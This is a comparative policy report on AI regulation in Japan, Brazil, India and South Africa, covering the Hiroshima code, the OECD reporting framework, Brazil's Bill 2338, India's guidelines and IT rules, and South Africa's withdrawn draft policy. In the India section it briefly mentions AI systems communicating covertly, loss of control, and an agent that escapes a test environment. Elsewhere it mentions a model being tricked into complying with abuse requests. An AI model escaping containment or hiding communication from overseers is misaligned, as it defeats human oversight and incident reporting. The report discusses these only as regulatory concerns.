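The working group heard from six companies on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese office supported binding rules, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, but only for frontier developers. Google urged the government to avoid duties that apply before release, and to limit incident reports to cases that actually cause serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese model developer, wanted the rules to apply equally to companies and servers abroad. Each position suits its company. Anthropic already does much of what it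 proposed, and SB Intuitions competes with foreign developers.

On 27 November a government panel outlined the bill. Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and the government could punish businesses that disobey its orders, according to a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet soon. The outline from earlier in the month gave no maximum fine, but *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum at 100 million yen (about $628,000), with up to a year in prison for individuals. If that is right, the fine would be about thirty times South Korea's maximum but still small for a frontier developer.

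### The Hiroshima Process code

Japan had more influence on foreign developers through a voluntary code than through its own law, at least on paper. It used its 2023 G7 presidency to start the Hiroshima Process, named after the city where the leaders met that May. In October the G7 published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that in December 2023 the G7 endorsed a wider policy framework that combines the code with guidelines.

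Five of the code's eleven actions concern the safety of the models. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before release and throughout a model's life, and look for flaws and misuse after release. They should have a risk management policy and disclose it. They should also protect their models against theft and sabotage, including by their own staff, and prioritize research on safety and social risks.

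Three actions are about sharing information. Developers should publish what their systems can and can't do and which uses are appropriate, tell governments and other developers about incidents, and help people recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. The remaining three are to work on problems such as climate change and health, to support international technical standards, and to protect personal data and intellectual property.

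The code is broader than California's law, which concentrates on catastrophic risk, but much less precise. Developers decide which risks are serious and how much testing is appropriate. Nobody has the authority to rule that a company has breached the code, so a company can claim to follow it without much fear of contradiction.

### Reporting through the OECD

G7 governments tried to address this weakness by asking companies to report their practices. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a public reporting framework in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers online without auditing them.

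The questionnaire has seven parts:

- how the company identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its advanced AI systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks or traces AI-generated content
- what research it does on safety and social risks
- how its work benefits people and the wider world

Most of the questions are open-ended. In the first part, for example, a company must explain how it defines and classifies risks, how it tests a system before moving beyond development, and whether it uses independent experts. One company can answer the last question by describing a long external test of every model, and another by describing a single workshop with academics. The framework makes both answers easy to find, but readers have to judge which company is doing more.

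Twenty organisations reported in the first round, which the OECD published in April 2025. They included several of the most important American developers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. Many of the participants are far from the frontier of AI development, and no Chinese developer took part.

The OECD's September 2025 analysis of the twenty reports found that the organisations used a range of methods to evaluate risks, including red-team testing, and that tools for tracing AI-generated content were still at an early stage outside some large technology companies. The analysis is a helpful survey of common practice, but it relies on companies' own accounts, and companies that chose to report are likely to be more careful, or more confident about their records, than those that did not. It can't show whether the code led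 anyone to do more testing.

In May 2024, Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, initially with 49 countries and regions, to win support for the process beyond the G7. Members support the aims of the process, but they don't have to pass a law or make their companies report. Both Basic Plans present the group as a way to work with Southeast Asia and developing countries. Most members have no frontier developer that could follow the code, so the group is useful mainly for getting governments to agree on what they expect of foreign companies.

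### Does voluntary disclosure change anything?

Supporters of the framework can argue that asking companies the same questions gradually makes their practices more alike. Before the framework existed, each company chose what to disclose and how to present it. Now a safety manager at NTT can read Google's answer to the same question and copy what seems useful, and a customer can ask why another supplier left it blank. A company that describes its safeguards in public also takes a risk if it abandons them, because journalists and former employees can compare its conduct with its answers.

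The process can also shape later laws. Anthropic's Japanese office asked the working group to let a company count its Hiroshima report towards any legal duty to report, as part of a system in which several countries accept the same evaluation and report. The group's outline likewise favours rules compatible with those abroad. If Japan accepted the idea, the voluntary questionnaire would become part of binding regulation, and other members of the Friends Group could adopt the same form instead of designing their own.

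Sceptics would reply that frontier developers already publish most of this. They release long documents about how they tested major models, and several had published safety frameworks before the questionnaire existed. California's law now requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks. A company can therefore answer many of the OECD's questions by summarising or linking to its own documents. The questions also concern the organisation as a whole, so a report may contain little about the particular model that worries a government.

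The sceptics have the better case on frontier developers, whose reports seem to add convenience more than new information. A developer with something to hide can also decline to take part. The supporters have a stronger case on smaller companies. Many of these had never explained their safety practices in public and are too small to fall under California's rules, though they do not build the models that governments fear most.

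The evidence for the framework would be stronger if it showed that a developer had adopted a new safeguard after reading another company's report or struggling to answer one of the questions. This may have happened, but the first round of reports couldn't show it because there were no earlier reports to compare them with. Anthropic was among the first companies to report, and in November 2026 its Japanese office told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient".

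## Brazil: a broad AI bill that has not become law

Brazil's Senate approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The bill goes further than the South Korean and Japanese acts. It would ban some AI systems, give rights to people affected by AI, and make developers pay for the copyrighted works they train on. But two years later the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has not voted on it. For now, the data protection authority, ANPD, is the Brazilian body best placed to influence a foreign developer, and it has to rely on laws about personal data and children.

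### What the Senate approved

A commission of jurists drafted the first version of the bill, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it. Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the member responsible for the text), spent much of 2024 negotiating with business groups, artists and unions. Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato (2024). *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) is the fullest account in English. Zanatta and Rielli are enthusiastic about the bill, but their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped with the original draft and campaigned for it.

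Like the EU's AI Act, the bill sorts AI systems by risk. It bans those with excessive risk:

- systems that induce people to harm themselves or others, or exploit their vulnerabilities to do so
- systems that predict crime from a person's character or past behaviour
- systems that enable people to make or spread sexual abuse material involving children
- illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities
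- autonomous weapons
- live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, except in cases such as finding a missing person or investigating a serious crime with a judge's permission

The high-risk class covers twelve areas, including hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis, essential services, courts, policing and border control. Regulators could add others. Credit scoring is not among the twelve, although consumer groups argued for including it, so a model that rejects loan applicants would not automatically be classed as high-risk. South Korea's high-impact category does include lending.

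The bill would give everyone affected by an AI system the right to know they are dealing with one, as well as rights to privacy and protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the result and request human review. For example, if an employer in Curitiba used an American model to turn down job applicants, a rejected applicant could ask the employer for the reasons, in plain language and free of charge. But the employer might not know them, and the bill allows companies to protect trade secrets when they explain a decision.

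### Which duties would reach the builder of a model

*Brazil's AI Act*, by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, explains that the bill would apply to any company whose AI has effects in Brazil, wherever the company is based. It would impose duties on developers, distributors and "applicators", who use a system for their own benefit. One company can have more than one of these roles. The American developer in the hiring example would have some duties, but many would fall on the employer.

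| Provision | Company that builds the model | Company that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | Yes, if it develops or sells one | Yes, if it uses one |
| Impact assessment for high-risk systems | If it puts such a system on the market; otherwise it may have to supply information | If it introduces the system |
| Explanation, appeal and human review | Rarely, as it seldom makes the decision | Yes |
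| Documentation for general-purpose systems with systemic risk | Yes | No |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Yes, if its system generates the content | Possibly, if it offers the system as its own |
| Disclosing and paying for copyrighted training material | Yes | Only if it trains a model itself |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |

The documentation duty is the closest the bill comes to a safety rule for frontier developers. Before release, the developer of a general-purpose or generative system with systemic risk would have to document its tests and the risks it could not remove. The bill defines systemic risk by a system's potential to significantly harm fundamental rights. It sets no training compute threshold, so a developer could not tell whether its system was covered until regulators clarified the definition.

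An earlier, stricter draft required the developer of any generative system to identify, analyse and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before selling it. Gomes deleted that article days before the vote, Brasil de Fato reported. The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Under the bill, a developer could therefore legally train a dangerous model and use it internally, whereas California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use.

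The ban on systems that enable child abuse material may be much stricter. It applies to developers, so it would cover the maker of an image model as well as the firm that builds an app on it. Read literally, it might even prohibit a model that refuses such requests if a determined user can trick it into complying. A regulator would presumably ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions, but the bill would be clearer if it specified them.

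The bill sets a maximum fine of 2 percent of a company's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation. The cap is roughly 450 times South Korea's maximum fine. It limits the fine for companies that earn more than R$2.5 billion a year in Brazil, so for them the maximum fine falls as a share of revenue as their revenue there grows.

### Paying for training material

Copyright has become the most contentious part of the bill. An American developer that trained a model on lyrics by a composer in Recife would have to publish a summary of the protected works it used, and the composer could forbid it to use the lyrics. Removing the lyrics from its data after training would not free the developer from liability for damages.

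The developer would also have to pay for using the lyrics. Composers could negotiate as a group, and the price would take account of the developer's size and the effects on competition. Only rights holders living in Brazil could claim payment. Universities, museums, libraries and similar bodies would be exempt if they obtained the works lawfully, had no commercial purpose and used no more than they needed.

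The musicians Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Milton Nascimento and the actor Fernanda Torres were among those who signed a letter to the senators. Artists wanted credit for their work, fair pay and the right to refuse its use. Creators argue that AI companies will otherwise take value from their work and give nothing back, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. They cite lawsuits around the world as evidence that this is already happening. A right to refuse does little to help someone whose work has already been used to train a model, which is a good reason to want payment as well.

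The technology industry replies that compulsory payment would be stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States. It warns that companies would train their models elsewhere. Brazil would then lose some of the benefit of its R$23 billion AI investment plan and of the tax breaks it is considering for data centres. Senator Marcos Rogério argued more cautiously that copyright was too complex to settle in this bill. He proposed removing the copyright provisions, but Gomes refused.

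Whether the industry's warning holds depends on where the duty to pay applies. If developers owed money only for training in Brazil, they could avoid paying by training in Texas. Brazil would lose data centres, and its composers would get little from frontier developers, who already train elsewhere. If developers owed money for any model they offered to Brazilians, they would have to pay or leave the market, wherever they trained it.

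The bill's general rule about effects in Brazil favours the second interpretation. But a country's copyright law usually covers only copying within its borders, so a developer could reasonably argue for the first. Deputies should settle this point before they debate rates, because it determines whether the largest developers would pay.

Disclosure raises a more practical problem. *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026), by the law firm Demarest, lists summaries of data sets, instead of a record of every work, among the options under discussion. A summary would spare developers an enormous task and protect some of their secrets. But the composer in Recife might learn from it only that a developer had used lyrics websites, and not whether the developer had used any of the composer's songs.

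### Two years in the Chamber

The bill went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal records. The Chamber set up a special committee that May, with Luisa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. According to a post by the company Brownpipe, the committee had ten plenary sessions in which to produce an opinion. It held twelve public hearings by September but issued no opinion.

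The committee also had a constitutional problem. The Senate's text makes ANPD the coordinator of a national system of AI regulators, but under Brazil's constitution only the executive can propose laws that create administrative structures of this kind. A court might therefore strike down the provisions that assign enforcement.

The government responded on 8 December 2025 with a companion bill, 6237/2025, which the Chamber attached to the main one in March 2026. The companion bill would create a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence to set guidelines and advise the president. Existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors, and ANPD would cover the rest. ANPD could also write binding rules on incident reports and impact assessments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*. The government's bill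 leaves the main choices about developers' duties to Congress.

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, then agreed with Ribeiro, the rapporteur, that Ribeiro would deliver his opinion on 19 May 2026 and the full Chamber would vote on 27 May. Neither happened on time. The law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the approaching elections. On 9 June, Motta said that Ribeiro was still writing the opinion and that the bill could not advance without talks with the Senate first, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

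The elections are over, but the AI bill has not visibly advanced. The government's priorities for the rest of the year were betting, debt relief and large technology platforms, according to *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos* (Verenicz, 2026). The platform bill is separate and would give Brazil's competition authority more power. On 2 December, Motta announced three weeks of concentrated voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget as a main priority, according to *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026). Ribeiro does not appear to have delivered an opinion on the AI bill, and no date for a vote has emerged.

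A vote before the recess is still possible but would be a surprise. If the Chamber passed an amended bill, the Senate would have to consider it again, so a finished law is unlikely before 2027. The new deputies take office on 1 February as part of a more right-wing Congress. Under the Chamber's internal rules, bills from the Senate and the executive carry over to a new legislature, but temporary committees do not. The new Chamber could therefore continue with the existing bill, but it would probably need a new committee, and Ribeiro might not remain rapporteur.

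Deputies have other AI bills to consider. In June 2026 a committee approved one on consumers' rights, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Bill 762/2026 would require companies to obtain certification and register before operating high-impact or critical AI systems in Brazil. It would let officials keep such a system off the market until it meets their requirements, a power they would largely lack under Bill 2338. However, Bill 762 is newer, and the Senate has not approved it.

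### What regulators can do without the law

ANPD can already act when an AI company uses personal data, under the General Data Protection Law of 2018 (LGPD). The law also applies to foreign companies that handle the data of people in Brazil. A developer may come under the LGPD while it is still collecting training data, long before a Brazilian firm builds on its model.

In July 2024, ANPD used this power to order Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' personal data, including their public Facebook and Instagram posts, and threatened a fine of R$50,000 a day. At the end of August, it let Meta resume after the company agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object, but it kept the ban on using data from users under 18 while its inquiry continued. Few governments of countries without a frontier developer have made a company change how it trains its models, as ANPD did with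 Meta's use of Brazilian data. But the case concerned privacy, so ANPD could not have used the order to demand tests for dangerous capabilities.

In January 2025 the authority barred Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World identity project (formerly Worldcoin), from paying Brazilians to have their irises scanned. It reasoned that payment could undermine free consent, and later upheld the ban. World uses the scans to distinguish people from bots, so the case was more about biometric data than AI models. Barbieri Advogados cite both cases as evidence that ANPD will confront major technology companies. They also note that the authority has few technical staff and issued its first significant sanction only in 2023, and they think meaningful enforcement of an AI law might not begin until 2030 or later.

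The law protecting children online, Law 15.211/2025 (the ECA Digital), gives ANPD another way to regulate developers. It took effect on 17 March 2026 and covers services that children are likely to use, even if the company intended them for adults. A foreign company that offers a general-purpose chatbot in Brazil therefore has to consider children's safety and privacy when it designs the service. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), terms of use that say users must be 18 are unlikely to be enough.

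Like South Korea's labelling rule, this duty falls on the company that provides the chatbot, so a developer that only supplies the model may leave most of the work to its customer. ANPD has also started by monitoring app stores and operating systems rather than chatbots. These are a sensible place to check users' ages, since a few companies control access to thousands of apps, but ANPD learns little this way about how models behave when children talk to them.

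The authority is also running a regulatory sandbox in which companies test AI under its supervision until December 2026. The three participants work on security for AI agents, railway management and medical AI. None is a frontier developer, so officials may learn how to supervise AI but do not get access to the most capable models before release.

Other Brazilian regulators mostly deal with particular uses:

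- **Elections.** The electoral court restricts the publication and promotion of certain new AI-generated content from 72 hours before voting until 24 hours after it ends.
- **Medicine.** Since August 2026, the Federal Council of Medicine has prohibited AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients. Doctors must make the final decision.
- **Telecommunications.** Operators must follow eight principles, including reliability and non-discrimination, when they use AI.
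- **Courts.** Judges remain responsible for their decisions, and suppliers may have to document their models and accept audits.

The rules for courts could influence a foreign developer through contracts, if the developer wanted the judiciary's business enough to accept an audit. A hospital has less leverage over its supplier, though it can stop using a chatbot that breaks the medical council's rules.

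## India and South Africa: governing AI without an AI law

India and South Africa have no law specific to AI. India chose to rely on existing law in November 2025, but its government has since decided that it needs a new law and is late in publishing its proposals. South Africa had produced only a draft policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026 because the draft cited nonexistent academic sources. In both countries, existing law applies more clearly to banks, hospitals and social networks than to the foreign companies that train the models they use.

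### India's guidelines

India's IT ministry, MeitY, published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, wrote them after the ministry had received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft. They are soft law. The committee adapted its seven principles, or sutras, from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

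- **Trust is the foundation.** People will not adopt AI that they do not trust.
- **People first.** Humans should have final control as far as possible.
- **Innovation over restraint.** Other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.
- **Fairness and equity.** AI should not discriminate, least of all against marginalised communities.
- **Accountability.** Responsibility depends on a company's function, the risk and the care it took.
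- **Understandable by design.** Users and regulators should get explanations they can follow.
- **Safety, resilience and sustainability.** Systems should withstand shocks and use resources efficiently.

The preference for innovation has the clearest practical consequences. The committee advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary, and to prioritise real and present harm. It also said that India's general approach is to govern the uses of AI through sector regulators, "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself". India therefore placed duties on deployers and made developers' commitments mostly voluntary.

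The committee thought that India could deal with many AI harms under its existing laws. Prosecutors can use the Information Technology Act and the criminal code against someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs the use of personal data to train models. The committee also found gaps. For example, Indian law bans prenatal sex tests, which some parents use to abort girls, but a model that analyses scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. The committee wanted the government to find such gaps and amend the laws one at a time.

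This approach depends on the existing laws working. The data protection act was not yet in force when the committee relied on it. In August 2026, the act's requirements on children's data had still not fully taken effect, according to Nadkarni's IAPP column, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

The committee considered the more extreme risks, including AI systems that communicate covertly with each other and loss of control that disrupts public order. It proposed human checks at critical decisions, automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people, and regular testing in critical sectors. It also asked anyone developing or deploying AI in India to publish reports on the risks to people there and to send sensitive parts confidentially to regulators, but a frontier developer that publishes nothing about India faces no penalty.

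### Graded liability and the incident database

Suppose a clinic in Pune uses an Indian company's app, built on an American model, to read chest scans, and the app misses a tumour. Under the graded liability that the committee favours, each party's responsibility would depend on what it did, how much risk it could have anticipated and how careful it was. The clinic might be liable for letting the app decide without a doctor, and the app company for never testing it on Indian patients. The American developer might be liable if it had hidden a known weakness in reading images.

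The committee did not work out how to divide liability. It left officials to recommend principles, and noted the Reserve Bank committee's suggestion that regulators tolerate a first or one-off error. The patient's family therefore still has to sue under ordinary consumer or negligence law, and a court would have to decide how much an American developer should have foreseen about a clinic in Pune.

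The committee also proposed a national database of AI incidents. Regulators would run local databases in a common format, and the national system would collect data from them. Companies and individuals could report harm confidentially, without the threat of penalties. The committee wanted evidence of the harm AI causes in India before officials decide which uses are risky.

A system without penalties may well attract more honest reports from hospitals and banks than South Korea's 24-hour deadline would. But a foreign developer whose agent has escaped a test environment has little reason to tell India. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from February, listed the working database as a medium-term task, with only the groundwork due sooner.

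India also wants to build legal requirements into the technology itself, which officials call a techno-legal approach. The committee's main example is DEPA, a system in which personal data moves between organisations only with a digital token that records consent. If developers used DEPA for training data, an auditor could check whether people had agreed to that use. The committee acknowledged that privacy tools can make models perform worse, and that DEPA has little effect on what a model does after training. A foreign developer that already has its data could ignore DEPA unless the law required its use.

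### Two new bodies without legal powers

MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a 13 April memorandum, created the body that coordinates AI policy across the government. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chairs the group, and junior minister Jitin Prasada is vice-chair. In an April column, Nadkarni lists other members, including the government's principal scientific adviser and chief economic adviser, the head of the state policy body NITI Aayog, senior civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs and science, and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

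The regulatory part of the group's mandate is to oversee matters that affect several sectors and issue guidelines that hold companies to Indian law. The group also has to study how AI affects jobs, plan a decade of AI deployment, and sort possible uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

Ravindran's committee had wanted the principal scientific adviser to chair this group and suggested including the central bank, the data protection board and the regulators for telecoms, competition and securities. The government put a minister in charge and left the regulators out. Leaving them out is odd, because India's policy relies on those regulators to enforce existing law.

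A Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group on regulation and on India's position in international talks, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, chairs the committee, whose members include Ravindran and representatives of three industry associations. Neither body can give companies orders. An official quoted in Infinity Compliance's *Govt keeps options open for future AI legislation*, a repost of a newspaper report, said both only advise the government and have no statutory authority.

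In April, officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for every company offering AI tools in India, including developers of language models, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). The group does not appear to have published any formal decisions.

### Where India does bind companies

India's most important binding rules for AI companies come from the Information Technology Act of 2000. The act applies to intermediaries, which store or transmit material for other people and include social networks, search engines and cyber cafés. Section 79 protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post, as long as it follows the government's rules.

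MeitY amended those rules on 10 February 2026 to cover AI-generated content, and the changes took effect ten days later. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports the summary Prasada gave Parliament in July. Intermediaries must take reasonable technical measures to stop users creating or spreading unlawful AI content. They must label lawful AI content and attach metadata that makes it traceable. They must also remind users of the rules at least once every three months, according to SCC Online (2026).

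The amendments also cut the deadlines for removing unlawful content of any kind from between 24 and 36 hours to two or three hours, as LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* explains. Speed matters a great deal to the victim of a sexual deepfake, but a platform with two hours to judge a political satire will be tempted to delete it. In the spring the ministry proposed stricter labels, which would have to stay visible throughout a video. The Editors Guild of India and other press bodies called for the draft's unconditional withdrawal, and the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of censorship.

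How the rules apply to a company that runs its own image generator or chatbot is less clear. Suppose a student in Chennai uses an American company's image generator to make a nude picture of a classmate, then posts it on a social network. The network is an intermediary and must remove the picture within hours. If the image generator is also an intermediary, the company should have had tools to stop the student, and it keeps its immunity if it had them. Otherwise, the company has neither the immunity nor the duties of an intermediary, and the classmate would have to show that the company broke some other law.

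Ravindran's committee doubted that Section 79 protected many systems that generate content, and recommended amending the act to settle this. When a member of Parliament asked about chatbots in July, Prasada replied that the answer depended on the nature of the service. The rules are even less likely to cover a developer that only supplies its model to an Indian app.

A company that breaks the rules loses its immunity. A social network with hundreds of millions of Indian users could then face claims over an enormous number of posts, a more serious threat than South Korea's $20,000 fine. But this threat gives a developer little reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, when no user has yet produced unlawful content.

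India's government can get a large American company to respond, but has found it harder to get the problem fixed. After investigators found paid advertisements involving child sexual abuse material on Meta's platforms, MeitY sent the company a notice, and a senior Meta executive later conveyed its regret to Vaishnaw. Nadkarni recounts that researchers reported AI-generated abusive advertisements continuing to appear after the first investigation.

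Courts have meanwhile applied older laws to AI. In April, judges in Mumbai and Delhi acted to protect the film actors Kartik Aaryan and Allu Arjun from deepfakes and unauthorised merchandise. In August, the Bombay High Court told platforms to remove deepfakes of a cabinet minister and asked why they had no effective process that would spare victims a lawsuit. Suing is harder for most victims, who have less money and influence than film stars and ministers.

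In the most important case for a frontier developer, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models. On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused interim relief, finding at this preliminary stage that copyright law's exception for fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of the articles for training. Ravindran's committee had thought the exception might not cover many types of AI training, because it was restricted to non-commercial use. Developers won't know what existing law requires of them until the courts settle the question.

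### India changes its mind

In December 2025, the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). On 9 July 2026, Krishnan announced that officials would begin drafting AI regulation. Later that month, Ojha's *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* (2026), in Business Standard's Hindi edition, reported that a new law might set a risk framework for any company launching an AI service in India.

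Officials were also reconsidering whether frontier developers should have an intermediary's immunity. One called it unfair for these companies to argue that they only provide a tool and are not responsible for what people make with it, according to AskFuzz, an automated summary of press reports. If Parliament adopted that view, the American company in the Chennai example would find it much harder to blame the student.

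On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days, covering safety and security, retraining for workers, inclusion and limits on harm (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). The minister still argued that a law alone could not regulate AI, and saw a large role for industry in putting the rules into practice. Two weeks later, he said the risks had crossed a threshold at which India should have a law (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*).

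Vaishnaw did not explain what had changed. Incidents involving AI agents had already revived the debate over binding oversight and independent testing, which Business Standard covered in September in *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). The government had also spent much of the year learning what the newest models could do.

The 30 days ended in early November without a consultation paper. On 6 December, the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). It is reasonable not to publish an outdated paper, but developers release stronger models every few months, so the ministry could give the same reason for another delay next spring.

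Sector regulators are acting without an AI law. India's telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on 30 October for the responsible use of AI in telecommunications. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) discusses these guidelines, which cover AI inside telecoms systems but not the general-purpose models that some of it may run on.

### South Africa's withdrawn policy

South Africa's communications department published a draft National AI Policy for comment on 10 April 2026. The news outlet News24 then discovered fictitious academic sources among its 67 references. At least six were false, apparently because someone had used an AI model to help write the document and had not checked the results. The draft itself called for "vigilant human oversight" of AI, as DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) points out. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister,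 announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April.

The false references did not make the policy's proposals wrong. The draft combined ideas from the EU's AI Act, UNESCO and the OECD with South Africa's constitution and the African philosophy of ubuntu, which emphasises people's connections to one another. It would have required organisations using AI to make their systems auditable, explain decisions, name someone accountable and let humans override important results. It did not settle how these organisations would share responsibility with the company that built the model.

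The draft also proposed a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board, an AI Regulatory Authority, an AI Ombudsperson and an AI safety institute. People would have been able to challenge decisions made with AI and seek redress. An "AI insurance superfund" would have compensated those affected when it was unclear who was liable.

The superfund addresses the difficulty of establishing who is liable when AI causes harm. Somebody in Durban who loses money because of an AI agent might have to sue a local app company, an American developer or both, and each could blame the other. A fund could compensate that person first and leave the companies to argue over liability. But the drafters did not explain who would finance the fund or how it would measure harm. DLA Piper presumes that taxpayers would finance it, in which case South Africans would be paying for the mistakes of foreign developers. A levy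 on AI companies would be fairer, though the government would have to make the foreign ones pay it.

The department formally withdrew the draft in a gazette notice dated 12 June, according to ITWeb. It had suspended two officials while it investigated, and began enforcing an internal policy on how its staff use AI. Nothing has replaced the draft nationally. The department planned to send a revised version to Cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027.

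It still hoped to finish the policy in the financial year that ends on 31 March 2027. That would leave about two months to collect comments, rewrite the text and get approval. The policy would not be binding either. Under the original timetable, requirements for high-risk uses would have begun the year after the policy was adopted, and phased full implementation the year after that.

### What applies in South Africa now

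South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) has a rule on automated decisions that India's data protection act lacks. Under section 71, an organisation may not subject someone to a decision with legal or substantial effects if the decision rests solely on automated processing that profiles the person. The profile might concern performance at work, creditworthiness, health or conduct.

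There are exceptions. For example, a lender in Johannesburg that uses an American model to assess loan applications may let the model approve a loan as requested. It may also let the model refuse one, provided that it protects the applicant's interests. This includes giving the applicant a chance to respond and enough information about the logic behind the decision to do so. Another law or an approved code of conduct can also permit automated decisions with suitable safeguards.

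Because of the word "solely", section 71 probably does not apply if an employee reviews each application and can overrule the model. South Korea's guidance on high-impact AI makes a similar distinction. A lender in either country might be tempted to avoid the rules by employing someone who approves whatever the model recommends.

POPIA puts most of its duties on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which in this example is the lender. The developer may never learn the applicant's name. The act can apply to a foreign company only if the company uses means in South Africa to process personal information. A developer that uses a data centre in Texas to collect South Africans' posts could argue that it uses no such means. Brazil's law more clearly covers data collected from people in Brazil, which helped the Brazilian regulator in the Meta case.

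South Africa's Information Regulator can fine an organisation up to R10 million, a meaningful amount for a small lender but not for a frontier developer. Other authorities apply their own laws. The health products regulator controls software that counts as a medical device. Credit law entitles a rejected borrower to ask for the main reason for the rejection. Under the Cybercrimes Act, sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent can be a crime even if the image is simulated.

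The African Union published a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, which called on member states to adopt their own policies. Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia have done so. The strategy is soft law, and the African Union has no regulator that could fine a developer under it, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. The strategy could still help African governments make similar demands of foreign companies, which would matter more to those companies than a different request from each government. South Africa was a natural candidate to lead because it has more organisations working on AI innovation than any other African country, according to DLA Piper.

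The following table compares how the two countries' existing laws treat four problems.

| Problem | India | South Africa | Effect on the model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of an adult | Criminal law; platforms must remove it within hours | Criminal law | Possible duties in India if it runs the service itself |
| Loan refused by a model | Financial regulation of the lender | POPIA and credit law | Usually none |
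| Personal data used for training | Data protection act, not yet fully in force | POPIA | Depends on where and how it gets the data |
| Model that could help make a weapon | No duty to test it | No duty to test it | None before release |

### Is it better to wait?

The best argument for using existing law is that it already protects people. A bank regulator can act on unfair lending now, while Brazil's Congress has been considering its AI bill for years and South Korea's safety duties may not yet apply to any model. Existing regulators also know their sectors, so an official who has inspected hospitals for a decade will probably understand a diagnostic app better than a new AI authority would.

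Waiting also lets a government learn from others' mistakes. An Indian law passed in 2024 might have covered chatbots in detail and agents barely at all. DLA Piper, which advises companies, wants South Africa to build on POPIA and other existing laws to avoid duplicate rules.

But sector regulators can supervise only the companies in their sectors. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, the electricity regulator can ask the grid operator why its defences failed, but it cannot easily question a developer in California about releasing the model or require it to report a near miss. The strongest recent evidence against relying on existing law comes from India, whose government argued for that approach but whose minister now accepts that AI's risks call for a law.

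Officials in India also have to consider domestic developers. The government is supporting 20 Indian model projects, and for the first four start-ups it chose, it provided 60 percent of its support for computing costs in exchange for equity. It would therefore be regulating companies that it partly owns. This need not prevent a law for frontier developers, because a threshold of 10^26 operations, as in South Korea and California, would almost certainly exempt Sarvam AI, whose supported model has 105 billion parameters. By the standard approximation for training compute, Sarvam would need about 160 trillion tokens of data to reach that threshold.

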